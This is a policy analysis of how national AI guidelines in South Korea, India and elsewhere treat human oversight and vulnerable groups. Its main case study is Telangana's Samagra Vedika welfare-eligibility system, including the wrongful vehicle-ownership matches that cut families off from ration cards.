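# Human oversight and the protection of vulnerable groups in national AI guidelines

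## What national AI guidelines ask for, and the terms they use

National AI guidelines are documents in which a government, or a body close to one, sets out how public agencies and companies should build and use artificial intelligence. Many date from 2019 or later, and their principles overlap considerably. They commonly require systems to be fair, which includes protecting the people whom a biased system is likely to harm. They also commonly require human oversight, meaning any arrangement by which people monitor, review, correct or stop an automated decision system. Oversight can make a system fairer if the person responsible notices unjust decisions and corrects them. Whether that happens depends on who the person is, what they can see and whose cases reach them.

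### A flag on a benefit claim

Suppose an official in a benefits office opens a claim for housing support that software has flagged for possible undeclared income. She can accept the flag, which stops payment while an investigator looks into the claim, or reject it and let the money go out. Another forty claims are waiting. Such technology is in ordinary use. For instance, APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital rights organisations, describe a welfare administration in South Korea that uses AI to monitor older people's health, detect fraud and identify recipients.

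The software in the benefits office is an automated decision system, which means software that makes a decision about a person or gives an official a score, flag or recommendation to use in making it. The definition deliberately includes software that only advises, because its advice effectively determines the outcome if officials nearly always accept it.

The official is a human in the loop, because a person must act on each case before the decision takes effect. The agency could instead let the software stop payments while a supervisor watches the overall results and steps in on exceptions, which would put a human on the loop. Or it could let the software run and wait for complaints, so that a claimant deals with a human only on appeal. A ministry could call any of these arrangements human oversight, so the phrase by itself commits it to very little.

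Meaningful human involvement, a narrower idea, is review by someone with the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome. The official with forty claims has the authority, since she can reject the flag. But she may not have enough time, and she may not have enough information if the screen shows a flag without reasons. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. An agency that keeps no record of overrides can't tell whether its reviewers are actually checking the recommendations. Recourse is the claimant's ability to have the decision explained, reviewed and reversed afterwards.

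### Bias, as it looks from the official's chair

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in a system's errors or outcomes between groups of people. Suppose software checks 10,000 claims from the majority population and 1,000 from a minority for fraud, and 2% of the claims in each group are fraudulent. The software catches 80% of the fraud in both groups, but it also flags 3% of honest majority claimants and 10% of honest minority claimants.

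| | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims with a flag | 160 | 16 |
| Honest claims with a flag | 294 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 35% | 14% |

About one in three flags on majority claims is correct, compared with about one in seven on minority claims, but they look the same on the screen. If the official checks payslips and bank statements carefully, she may well clear many of the 98 honest people one at a time. However, she can't tell from any single file that the flags are less reliable for one group than for the other. To see that, someone needs records of how hundreds of flagged cases turned out, sorted by group. The person best placed to compile them is a supervisor on the loop, who never sees the payslips. So an agency that wants to correct individual mistakes and also find the pattern behind them probably needs both the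 official and the supervisor.

A gap of 3% against 10% often comes from unrepresentative data. A fraud model learns from past investigations, and if investigators spent years looking mainly in one district, the records will show more fraud there whether or not more occurred. If a group has few records, the model has little data from which to learn what an honest claim from that group looks like. The gap can also come from proxies, which are data fields that stand in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for ethnicity. A model can still infer ethnicity from postcodes after the ethnicity column is deleted. *Human Rights & Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, Carli and Tang, 2025), a background paper for a seminar of Asian and European governments, lists welfare first among the fields where AI reproduces or amplifies existing social biases, ahead of employment, credit scoring and surveillance.

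Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how common it is among officials. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a recommendation more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs about a group. It would be especially damaging in the case shown in the table above, because the flags on minority claims are the least reliable, and an official who already suspects that minority would be the least inclined to override them.

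### Who counts as vulnerable

Vulnerable groups are people whom a system is more likely to treat wrongly, or who are less able to bear or contest the error. These are two different groups, and official texts tend to cover one better than the other, depending on whether they define vulnerability by listing groups or by describing people's situations.

A definition of vulnerable groups can list categories of people, such as children, women, disabled people and ethnic minorities. An auditor can check a list, and the categories usually reflect a known history of discrimination. A definition can also be based on a person's situation in relation to the decision-maker, such as whether she depends on the agency for rent or food and whether she could contest a wrong decision.

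A text that defines vulnerable people only by the usual list of groups, or only by their situation, would miss some of the people a system wrongs. Suppose the software in the benefits office wrongly flags two people. The first is a healthy man of fifty from the majority population who has no savings and reads official letters with difficulty. He could lose his home if a payment stops, but he belongs to no group on the usual list. The second is a minority accountant between jobs who has a year's savings and a good idea of how to file an appeal. A definition by situation leaves the accountant out, although on the numbers above an honest minority claimant is more than three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest majority one.

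South Korea's AI Basic Act, the country's general statute on AI, defines "AI-vulnerable groups" in Article 3(5) as people who have difficulty using AI products and services. The government must ensure that they take part in making policy. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft decree of May 2026, the science ministry proposed to add women with career breaks, jobseekers, employees of small and medium-sized firms outside the capital region, and farmers and fishers. The ministry proposed this because it considered that these people have poor access to expensive, high-performance AI. The government approved a revised decree on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

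Jobseekers are on the draft list, then, because they may lack access to good AI services, not because an automated decision system might misjudge their unemployment claims. Vulnerability here means having too little access to AI, whereas the fairness principles in most guidelines are about AI being applied badly to people.

The list also left out children and adolescents. On 22 June 2026 legislators introduced a bill to add them, and Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to expand AI vulnerable groups* (2026) gives their susceptibility to harm from AI as the motive. The bill had gone to committee by early August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), a news round-up of pending amendments. If it passes, the list will include some people who need more access to AI and others who need protection from it, and a single policy seems unlikely to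 serve both.

### Guideline, directive, statute

How much any of this wording matters to the claimant depends on the kind of document it sits in.

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Office for Artificial Intelligence and Government Digital Service, 2019), written with the Alan Turing Institute, is a typical voluntary guideline for British project teams. It advises them to make their projects "fair and non-discriminatory", consider effects on particular social groups and mitigate biases that may influence the model's results. It also sensibly advises teams to fit their governance to the project, since a model that filters spam raises fewer ethical difficulties than one that identifies vulnerable children. This comes close to tying the level of scrutiny to the people a model affects. But each team evaluates its own project and designs its own governance, and a family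 that the model misjudged could not enforce the guidance.

South Korea issued national AI ethics principles on 24 August 2026, setting out three core values and seven guidelines. Experts consulted for *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) considered the principles closer to a broad declaration of values than to enforceable rules. The government has promised to follow them with case-based guidance and checklists that organisations in each sector will fill in for themselves.

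A directive binds the government's own departments. A cabinet office or treasury issues it under powers it already holds, and departments must comply as they would with rules on procurement or staffing. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an example. A directive can be very detailed, because the office that issues it knows how the departments work. Its usual weakness is that enforcement happens inside government, so a claimant may benefit from the rules without having any right to invoke them. It also applies to private companies only through the contracts that departments sign with them.

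A statute comes from the legislature and can bind both agencies and companies, with regulators or courts to enforce it, but its strength varies from clause to clause. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the Korean act requires operators of high-impact AI to have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. They need only "make efforts" to carry out an impact assessment, which is a documented estimate, made before deployment, of whom a system may harm and how. An operator who skips the assessment after some show of effort has arguably complied, so the step that would identify the people most in need of oversight is close to optional.

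### How five countries word the two requirements

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* collects the headings of AI principles from around the world, mostly in versions from 2019 to 2024. Four of the rows below come from that collection. The Korean row reflects the statute as of 2026.

| Country | Text | Fairness or vulnerable groups | Human oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
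| New Zealand | *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa* (2020) | "Fairness and justice" | "Human oversight and accountability" |
| Singapore | AI Verify governance and testing framework | "Fairness" | "Human agency and oversight" |
| Japan | *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) | "Fairness, accountability, and transparency" | No separate heading; "Human-centric" comes nearest |
| Brazil | Bill of May 2023 | "Non-discrimination, justice, equity and inclusion" | "Human participation" |
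| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | "AI-vulnerable groups", in the sense of poor access to AI | Human management and supervision of high-impact AI |

These texts differ in standing as well as wording. The New Zealand principles come from AI Forum New Zealand, a membership organisation outside government. Singapore's AI Verify is a testing toolkit, which Dignum and colleagues class as soft law. Japan has passed an AI Promotion Act since its 2019 principles. The Brazilian row gives the principles of the bill as introduced. On human oversight and participation, the bill went further than Brazil's earlier national AI strategy, which had a heading for "human-centred values and fairness" but none for either of these.

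New Zealand's text pairs oversight with accountability in a heading, which suggests that oversight is a matter of who answers for the system. Singapore's pairs it with agency, which usually concerns people's control over their own choices. None of the headings joins oversight to fairness, but headings are weak evidence, since the body of a text may still connect the two. Brazil's bill may come nearest to connecting them, because it also contains a principle of due process and contestability, and a person who can contest a decision has at least a way to bring a human into the case.

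South Korea's rules are the most recent and have the force of law. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET's English translation, 2025) attaches its main duties to "high-impact AI", which covers systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in a set of listed areas. One area is judgments with a significant effect on an individual's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments. Another is decision-making by public bodies that affects the public, such as "qualification verification" for public services. The flag on the housing claim seems to fall well within this second area.

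The Act contains nothing more specific about welfare. 양 (2025) examined what the Act means for social security in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* and found no provisions on the field. The study recommended adding some in the lower-level decrees and including representatives of the social groups concerned on the national AI committee.

The Act also leaves some doubt about who owes the duties. Article 34 obliges "AI business operators" to manage risk, explain results, protect users, ensure human management and supervision, and keep documents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). The phrase "business operator" fits the company that supplies a fraud-detection system more easily than the welfare office that acts on its flags. This uncertainty has persisted in practice. In November 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported criticism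 that the Act leaves unclear who bears which duties, and that procedures for redress are inadequate when an AI system acts on its own and causes harm.

A separate Korean statute, the amended act on AI and data-based administration, does address public agencies directly. It took effect on 28 August 2026, and *AI가 내린 행정결정, 이의제기 어떻게?* (김, 2026), a newspaper article on how people can object to administrative decisions that involve AI, described its contents shortly beforehand. An agency that uses AI in a decision keeps the final authority and responsibility. It must take account of bias in the AI and its data, and it must assess the effect on basic rights before it introduces an AI service. This assessment duty is firmer than the duty to "make efforts" in the AI Basic Act, but agencies may skip the assessment for national security work and for matters that are simple and repetitive, or minor.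 The head of the agency decides whether an exception applies, after a non-binding consultation with the interior minister. An agency head could plausibly regard routine eligibility checks, which affect the largest number of poor people, as simple and repetitive.

The newspaper's main complaint is that the rules focus on assessment before deployment and provide little for errors and biases that appear later. They also do not clearly entitle a person to an explanation, an objection or a fresh decision by a human. Kim In-tae, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, recommended that the law provide for all of these, and that it let humans review and correct the AI's judgment wherever a decision seriously affects someone's rights. The complaint seems right, because a clause that leaves final responsibility with the agency establishes who is to blame for a wrongly stopped payment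 but does not ensure that a person reviews the case.

### Connected, or side by side

The same separation appears at the international level. On 6 October 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted solely to the human rights effects of AI. Thirteen states sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. Council resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, but governments borrow their language.

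Yuval Shany, a law professor, reviews the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The preamble has three segments. The middle one lists possible harms, including discrimination, profiling and negative effects on people in situations of vulnerability and marginalisation, "especially children and victims of racism". This wording combines the two methods of definition by starting from situation and then adding a short list. "Meaningful human oversight" is one of the general safeguards in the last segment, along with transparency, accountability and access to effective remedies. Shany's summary of the preamble does not link this oversight specifically to the people in the middle segment. He says the resolution also calls for human rights due diligence and impact assessments to identify adverse effects.

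La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a Swiss wire report, gives a stronger version of the oversight requirement, under which a human being must check every decision that involves AI. Taken literally, this rule helps protect vulnerable people by covering everyone. But an agency that must check every decision will have less time for each, and if it hires no one, an official could end up with forty claims waiting. Concentrating review on the cases where the system errs most, or where an error does most damage, would cover fewer decisions but allow more time for each. Which rule is better depends on staffing and on how well the agency knows its own error rates.

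The UN human rights office makes a related recommendation that is more modest and perhaps more useful. It urges states to invest in independent risk assessments that involve the people affected, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Such an assessment could show the benefits office who is wrongly flagged, which it does not currently know, provided that someone then uses the findings to decide which claims a human reviews and what the reviewer sees.

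That proviso is what to look for in a national text. For example, the rules for the benefits office might require a person to examine any flag on a claimant who depends on the payment for rent, give the reviewer the error rates for different groups, and let the claimant demand a new decision from someone else. Oversight and protection would then be connected, because the claimant's vulnerability would change what the reviewer has to do. Many texts instead have separate clauses on fairness and oversight. An agency can satisfy both by publishing a statement against discrimination and having an official click through the flags. The questions for each country are therefore whether its rules connect oversight to the groups they are meant to protect, and what happened to people in those groups once a system was running.

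## India: the AI Governance Guidelines and Telangana's welfare eligibility checks

India's national AI guidelines, released by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) on 5 November 2025, promise to protect vulnerable people and keep humans in control of AI. A welfare system in the southern state of Telangana shows the kind of problem those promises would have to address. By the time the guidelines were released, officials there had spent nine years using software to help judge who qualifies for subsidised food. Although officials could overrule the software when they decided on an application, families without a car went without subsidised rice because the software had matched them to someone else's car.

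### Who counts as vulnerable in the Guidelines

*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out seven principles, called sutras, followed by recommendations, an action plan and advice for companies and regulators. The committee that wrote them had eleven members, who came from the government, a technical university, a law firm and technology bodies. They adapted the sutras from the *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), which a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, had written for the financial sector three months earlier. The sutras that matter most for a welfare claimant are People First, which deals with human control, and Fairness and Equity. Another sutra, Innovation over Restraint, gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal.

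S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, writes in the foreword that the Guidelines back India's commitment to inclusion with "practical measures" against algorithmic bias, and that these measures will also "protect vulnerable groups against potential harm". The committee deals with bias and vulnerable groups in separate parts of the Guidelines.

Bias comes under the Fairness and Equity principle, which states that developers should design and test systems so that outcomes are fair and do not discriminate against anyone, "including those from marginalised communities". The committee also names exclusion as a risk, and a family that the state removes from a food list is excluded in this sense. The principle covers design and testing but does not specify who should review a decision once the system is running.

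The committee discusses vulnerable groups in the chapter on risk, after six general categories of risk. Its examples are children, whose attention recommendation engines exploit, and women, who are the main targets of AI-generated sexual deepfakes. The Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (February 2026), uses the same two examples. These serious harms come from online platforms and from people who misuse AI tools, and neither involves an agency making a decision about the child or the woman.

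| Part of the Guidelines | People it mentions | Harm in view | Main response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreword | "Vulnerable groups" | Algorithmic bias and other potential harm | "Practical measures" |
| Fairness and Equity | Marginalised communities | Exclusion, bias, discrimination | Fair design and testing |
| Risk assessment | Children and women | Recommendation engines, deepfakes | A risk framework for India, technical tools for child safety |
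| Loss of control | Nobody in particular | Systems that change unpredictably | Human in the loop, circuit breakers |
| Appendix on existing laws | Disabled people, transgender people, Scheduled Castes and Tribes (through the laws it lists) | Discrimination in hiring | Existing statutes |

The committee's definition is a list of groups, each with one typical harm. Telangana issues a household's food card in the name of its oldest woman, so when the state wrongly cancels a card, a woman formally loses it. Women are on the committee's list, but in a passage about fake pornography. A poor man in the same position is not on the list, although the word "marginalised" would probably cover him.

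The list of vulnerable groups could grow to include people who depend on the state for food, because the committee recommends a risk assessment framework that takes account of India's social and economic conditions and of risks to vulnerable groups. For now, the guidelines offer little basis for that addition. The glossary defines 28 terms, including "graphics processing unit", but does not define "vulnerable group". An illustrative appendix matches AI harms with existing laws in seven rows. The only row about discrimination concerns hiring, and none identifies the law that applies when a benefit is wrongly refused.

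### Oversight as a guard against loss of control

Under the People First principle, which applies to every sector, humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible". The committee adds that human oversight is essential for accountability. The central bank's wording was firmer. FintechBizNews' *7 Sutras For AI Adoption In Financial Sector* reproduces a summary in which AI should defer to human judgment, and Outlook Money's *RBI releases framework for AI use in financial sector* reports that humans should be able to override the system and hold final authority. The national version of the principle drops the power to override, though the document includes it later.

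The committee returns to human oversight under the heading "Mitigating Loss of Control", where it is concerned that AI systems can develop in ways nobody fully predicted. It recommends a human in the loop at critical decision points "where appropriate", so that people can review, override or supplement the output before it causes harm. In its list of recommendations at the end of the chapter, the committee is more forceful and recommends requiring human oversight to guard against loss of control, "especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure". Elsewhere it gives telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants as examples of critical infrastructure. The Press Information Bureau goes a little further in its summary, which uses the word "mandating" for oversight of these risks.

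The one recommendation in the AI Governance Guidelines that would require human oversight is about loss of control. When a ration office wrongly refuses a widow because its software mistook her for a car owner, the software is still doing the job the state bought it for, so a state food department could reasonably conclude that the recommendation does not apply.

Read more generously, the Guidelines could support a duty of human review. "Especially" does not mean "only", the committee cites People First as its reason for human review, and the decision to stop a family's food is surely a critical decision point. But this reading depends on a department's willingness to adopt it, since the Guidelines never say that a reviewer should look harder at a case because the person is poor, old or unable to appeal. In the previous section's terms, the Guidelines include both protection and oversight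 but do not connect them.

The glossary defines "human in the loop" broadly, as the involvement of human expertise in the AI lifecycle, particularly in training and deployment, to improve performance and reliability. An engineer who corrects training data would satisfy this definition. The committee seems to use the term in its usual, stricter sense in the passage on loss of control.

For systems that act too fast for people to oversee, such as high-speed trading, the committee suggests circuit breakers, automated checks and limits built into the system. A stock market circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. The committee does not extend the idea to public administration, but software can also cancel many people's benefits much faster than officials can check the decisions. A department could set its system to stop once cancellations in a district passed a certain number.

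### Voluntary measures, complaints and an incident database

The rest of the Guidelines relies mostly on voluntary measures: industry codes, technical standards and self-certification that nobody can enforce in court. The committee would encourage companies to adopt them by offering access to regulatory sandboxes (controlled trials with some legal immunity), public certification, technical help and a better chance of venture capital. It expects low-risk applications to need only basic commitments, and high-risk ones in fields such as health or finance to need more. As the industry matures, regulators may make some of these measures binding.

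The committee gives several reasons for this approach. India's main aim at this stage is to spread AI through the economy, and burdensome rules could hold back a young industry. Existing laws cover many of the risks. Voluntary measures can change as quickly as the technology does, and experience with them can provide evidence for binding rules later. Regulators also have limited capacity. The committee therefore advises them to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as mandatory approvals and licences, unless they consider such requirements necessary.

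These are reasonable grounds for not licensing start-ups, but they are much weaker when the system's user is a state government that can stop people's food. A food department isn't a young industry and doesn't need venture capital, and its claimants can't switch to another provider. The committee leaves some room for stricter treatment because it also advises regulators to prioritise real and present harm and threats to life, livelihood or well-being, which would easily include a wrongly cancelled food card.

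The committee leaves enforcement to the bodies responsible for each sector. In finance that is the Reserve Bank of India, which says its own committee attached 26 recommendations to its sutras. These include AI policies approved by a bank's board and reports on AI failures, including bias. The national committee's table of institutions, which is also only an illustration, lists ministries for agriculture, education and health and regulators for securities, insurance and telecoms, but no ministry or regulator for food distribution or social welfare.

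Grievance redressal, the Indian term for complaint handling, is the tool a claimant is most likely to encounter. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* ask any organisation that deploys AI to provide a visible complaints channel in several languages, to answer within a reasonable time and to use the complaints to improve the product. The language requirement matters because many Indian claimants read no English. The guidelines do not ask the organisation to keep paying a benefit until it has dealt with the complaint, or to have the decision remade by someone who took no part in the original.

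The committee also proposes a national database of AI incidents, fed by smaller databases that regulators would run. Organisations and individuals could report harm, and organisations could do so in confidence and without fear of penalties. Several hundred complaints from one state about the same kind of tag would point to a fault in the matching that no individual reviewer can see, because a single complaint about a wrongly attributed car looks like a clerical error. But people can report such harm only if they know that software caused it, and a family that received no notice and no reasons would have trouble doing so.

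On 19 December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, told parliament that the Guidelines create no new statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. He said they rely on existing laws, including the Information Technology Act and the data protection act (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). The release of the Guidelines on 5 November 2025 therefore did not change a claimant's legal position.

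### What India had set up by December 2026

*AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes online intermediaries' duties concerning synthetic media, in force since 20 February 2026, as India's first binding obligations specific to AI. Deepfakes, which the committee had used to illustrate women's vulnerability, thus became subject to enforceable rules within four months, while the principle on marginalised communities remained non-binding.

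The committee had proposed a coordinating body called the AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser and with regulators among its members. On 13 April the ministry instead announced an AI Governance and Economic Group chaired by the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The membership list in Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* includes the chief economic adviser and the senior civil servants for telecoms, economic affairs and science, but no regulator and nobody from a ministry that runs food or welfare programmes. An expert committee followed within days, with members from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes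 technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

The government's view of legislation changed during the year. In late April officials told Aryan that the new group would probably push for a unified legal framework for companies that develop and offer AI tools (*Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). In June Vaishnaw spoke of the need for new legislation (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). On 9 July Krishnan, who had signed the foreword, said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* for August treated this as a real departure from the position of the previous December. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments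 in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

Some of the technical groundwork is also incomplete. The committee had pointed out that developers need representative Indian datasets to test whether a system is fair. In October, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, still complained of a lack of Indian benchmarks in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The same month, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026), the ministry published a handbook on a consent-based method of sharing data for AI training. The method protects people whose data goes into a model, but the committee itself says it has a limited role in governing how the model affects people afterwards.

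Ministry sources said in September that a duty to report AI safety incidents to the authorities already existed, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). The Guidelines describe one such duty, which requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents to the national response team within six hours. If the sources meant this duty, it would not help someone whose food card the state had wrongly cancelled, because that is not a cybersecurity incident.

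### How Samagra Vedika finds a car owner

Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, shows how such an error happens. The fullest public account is an Al Jazeera investigation from January 2024, which the Pulitzer Center published as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). Posidex Technologies, a private company, built the system in 2016 for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food rations that year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018.

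To qualify for rations, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside, or 200,000 in a town. It must not own a four-wheeled vehicle, and no member may have a regular job or own a business such as a shop or a rice mill. To check this without visiting anyone, the state has to find the same family in up to 30 databases, including the vehicle register, the property tax rolls and the payroll. These databases share no common identity number, and clerks have spelled the names differently in each.

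Amnesty International, which spent a year trying to audit the system, explains the technique, called entity resolution. Its purpose is to decide which records refer to the same person. An exact comparison of names would fail constantly, since one office may write "Murali" and another "Muralee". The software estimates how likely two records are to match, and it does so in stages:

1. It cleans the data, discards pairs of records that clearly can't match and groups the ones that might. Telangana had more than 380 million records, so comparing every record with every other would take far too long.
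2. It compares the records within each group and gives each pair a similarity score. Names and addresses appear in all the databases. The state also seems to use dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names where it has them.
3. It treats pairs above a chosen threshold as matches and clusters them into a profile of one person.

Samagra Vedika then checks the profile against the ration rules and tags the household as ineligible if a close enough match breaks one of them.

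The threshold in the third stage affects which errors the software makes. If the state sets it high, the software will fail to connect "Murali" with "Muralee", and a car owner may continue to receive subsidised rice. If the state sets it low, the software will join records that belong to different people, and a poor man may be listed as the owner of a stranger's car. With any given matching method, reducing one kind of error risks increasing the other. The state loses some grain when the software misses a car owner, but a family can lose its food because of a false match.

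Amnesty argues that the state has an incentive to set the threshold low, because the system must find enough ineligible people to justify its cost. Amnesty is inferring this, because the state has not published the threshold. As evidence, it cites a presentation Telangana gave to the World Bank, which put savings from reduced "leakage" first and avoiding false accusations much later. That order is suggestive, though any government would probably put savings first when presenting to a bank.

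Outsiders have not been able to check whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups, such as people whose names officials transliterate in many different ways or people with many namesakes. The state refused the journalists' request for the source code, saying that the company had "rights over" it. Amnesty planned to feed invented records into EntityMatch, the general product on which Samagra Vedika is based, to see which ones it matched, but access was too expensive.

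### The official's side of the desk

Before 2016, officials checked applicants by visiting them and inspecting their documents. Physical checks remained compulsory afterwards, but the state also told officials to look up the system's result before deciding. According to the Pulitzer Center account, officials had to give reasons and evidence if they rejected the result, but not if they accepted it.

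An official who accepts an "ineligible" tag has finished with the file, but to override it she has to show that the family does not own a car, which is hard to document. She also takes a personal risk, because an override leaves a document with her name on it that her superiors can find if the family turns out to have a car, whereas a wrongly accepted tag leaves no record of anyone's judgment. A conscientious official could therefore accept nearly every tag because the procedure makes that easier, even if she had no automation bias.

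On paper, the arrangement satisfies the People First principle because a human has final control and can override the system before it causes harm. Of the four things that meaningful human involvement requires, the official clearly has authority, but it is less certain that they have the necessary information. S. Q. Masood, an activist who helps excluded families, told the reporters that people used to get answers from local officials, who now "just don't know". An agency could even out the burden on officials by asking them for reasons when they accept a tag as well as when they reject one.

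All this concerns applications, which an official had to decide. The state also cancelled existing cards in very large numbers, and it is unclear whether anyone reviewed each case. Lawyers for the excluded families told the Supreme Court that the state gave people no hearing before cancelling their cards.

### Bismillah Bee's application

Bismillah Bee is a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living and shares a three-room house in a Hyderabad slum with twelve relatives. Official records list the family as below the poverty line. Her card entitled the family to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees.

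The state cancelled the card in 2016. Officials left her renewal application undecided for four years, then rejected it in 2021, saying the family owned a four-wheeler. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw and was dying of mouth cancer. Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. No official visited the family's home. She told the reporters that a visitor could have seen how they lived.

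With help from Masood's organisation, she found the car's registration number and then its real owner, which was the official's job. The officials agreed that the algorithm had made a mistake but still refused her the card, this time saying that the family's income was over the limit. According to the reporters, it was not. She also qualified separately as a widow and as a person over 60. In January 2024 she still had no card, more than seven years after the state had cancelled hers.

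Only one of the two failures here was in the software. The false match was an ordinary failure of entity resolution, but the second refusal came from people who had the correct facts about the car. They may have believed that the income was too high, or they may have found it easier to look for another ground than to reverse the result. It is unclear from the record which. A rule requiring human review would have changed nothing, because people did review the case. A complaints channel would have changed little, since she did complain and won her point.

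She was also vulnerable in both ways, because the system misclassified her family and she had no savings to live on while she waited for a correction. She needed help from an organisation with experience of vehicle records to get the tag overturned, and most families that lose a card have no such help.

### The state's defence

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in Telangana's IT department, defended the system to the reporters by saying that the in-person verification it had replaced was "based on the discretion of officials, opaque and misused and led to corruption". He added that various departments had tested the system on samples in different places and found "very high levels of accuracy", and that field checks improved accuracy further. He said every state tries to reduce both wrongful inclusion and wrongful exclusion.

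Corruption is a real risk in India's food programme, which is one of the largest in the world. The government has repeatedly found officials who diverted subsidies and claimants who lied about their circumstances. An official who can approve anyone at will can also sell approvals. Requiring officials to justify an override is therefore a sensible control, since a bribed official would have to invent evidence and sign it. But the same requirement applies to an honest official who wants to correct a mistake, and it does nothing about an official who turns away an eligible family.

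The government's claim of transparency is harder to accept when it won't release the code, the data formats or the results of its accuracy tests. The state's lawyer gave the Supreme Court a different defence, saying that the cancellations were part of a nationwide exercise.

The state also said that the system attributes a vehicle or a house to the wrong person in less than 5% of all cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors. Whether this is a good result depends on what counts as a "case". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software checks 100,000 households, of which 5,000 own a car. It correctly tags 4,500 of these as car owners, and wrongly tags 2% of the other 95,000 households, or 1,900. The false tags affect only 1.9% of all households checked, which is below the state's figure, but they make up about 30% of the 6,400 tags. The official sees only the tags, so she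 would need to know what share of them are false.

### What the re-verification figures can and cannot tell

Evidence from outside the state's own tests came through the courts. After the Telangana High Court refused to take up Masood's petition to look into the cancellations, he went to the Supreme Court. In April 2022 it ordered the state to verify in the field all the ration cards it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. According to Deccan Herald, the judges noted that the state had considered 17 parameters, said it should have been more cautious, and asked its chief secretary to explain how the cancellations had happened. They also told the authorities to deal quickly with cardholders' grievances.

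The order sent officials back to people's homes, as Bismillah Bee had wanted, but in practice the published results cover people who applied for verification. Of 491,899 applications, the state had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 by July 2022, the latest date for which the reporters could find figures.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications per deleted card | 491,899 of about 1.9 million | 26% |
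| Applications processed | 205,734 of 491,899 | 42% |
| Approvals among processed applications | 15,471 of 205,734 | 7.5% |
| Approvals per deleted card | 15,471 of about 1.9 million | 0.8% |

The total number of deleted cards is uncertain. The investigation gives 1.9 million, while Deccan Herald gives 2.1 million, which would lower the last figure to 0.7%.

The reporters' 7.5% is a share of the applications that officials had dealt with, and about three quarters of the deleted cards led to no application. People who knew that they owned a car had little reason to apply, so the applicants were probably more likely to be eligible than the rest. The figure therefore doesn't support the reporters' conclusion that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. It also doesn't show, as they claimed, that the margin of error was much higher than the state had admitted, because the state's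 5% has a different and unexplained denominator.

Using the 0.8% figure would be a worse mistake, because it treats everyone who had not yet received an approval as rightly excluded. That group includes 286,165 applicants whose files the state had not yet processed. If officials approved those at the same rate, total approvals would rise to about 37,000, or 1.9% of the deleted cards. The group also includes every eligible family that never applied because it had moved, had not heard of the court order or couldn't manage the paperwork, and these families are likely to be the least able to bear the loss.

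Both figures also count approvals by officials who worked for the government that had cancelled the cards. The investigation found that such officials often sided with the algorithm even when people brought proof, so some refusals may have been wrong too. Families' circumstances had also changed. A household that owned a van in 2016 might have sold it by 2022, and its approval would then not show whether the original decision was correct. The state also cancelled cards for reasons other than matching errors by Samagra Vedika. The lawyers mentioned wrong entries of Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number.

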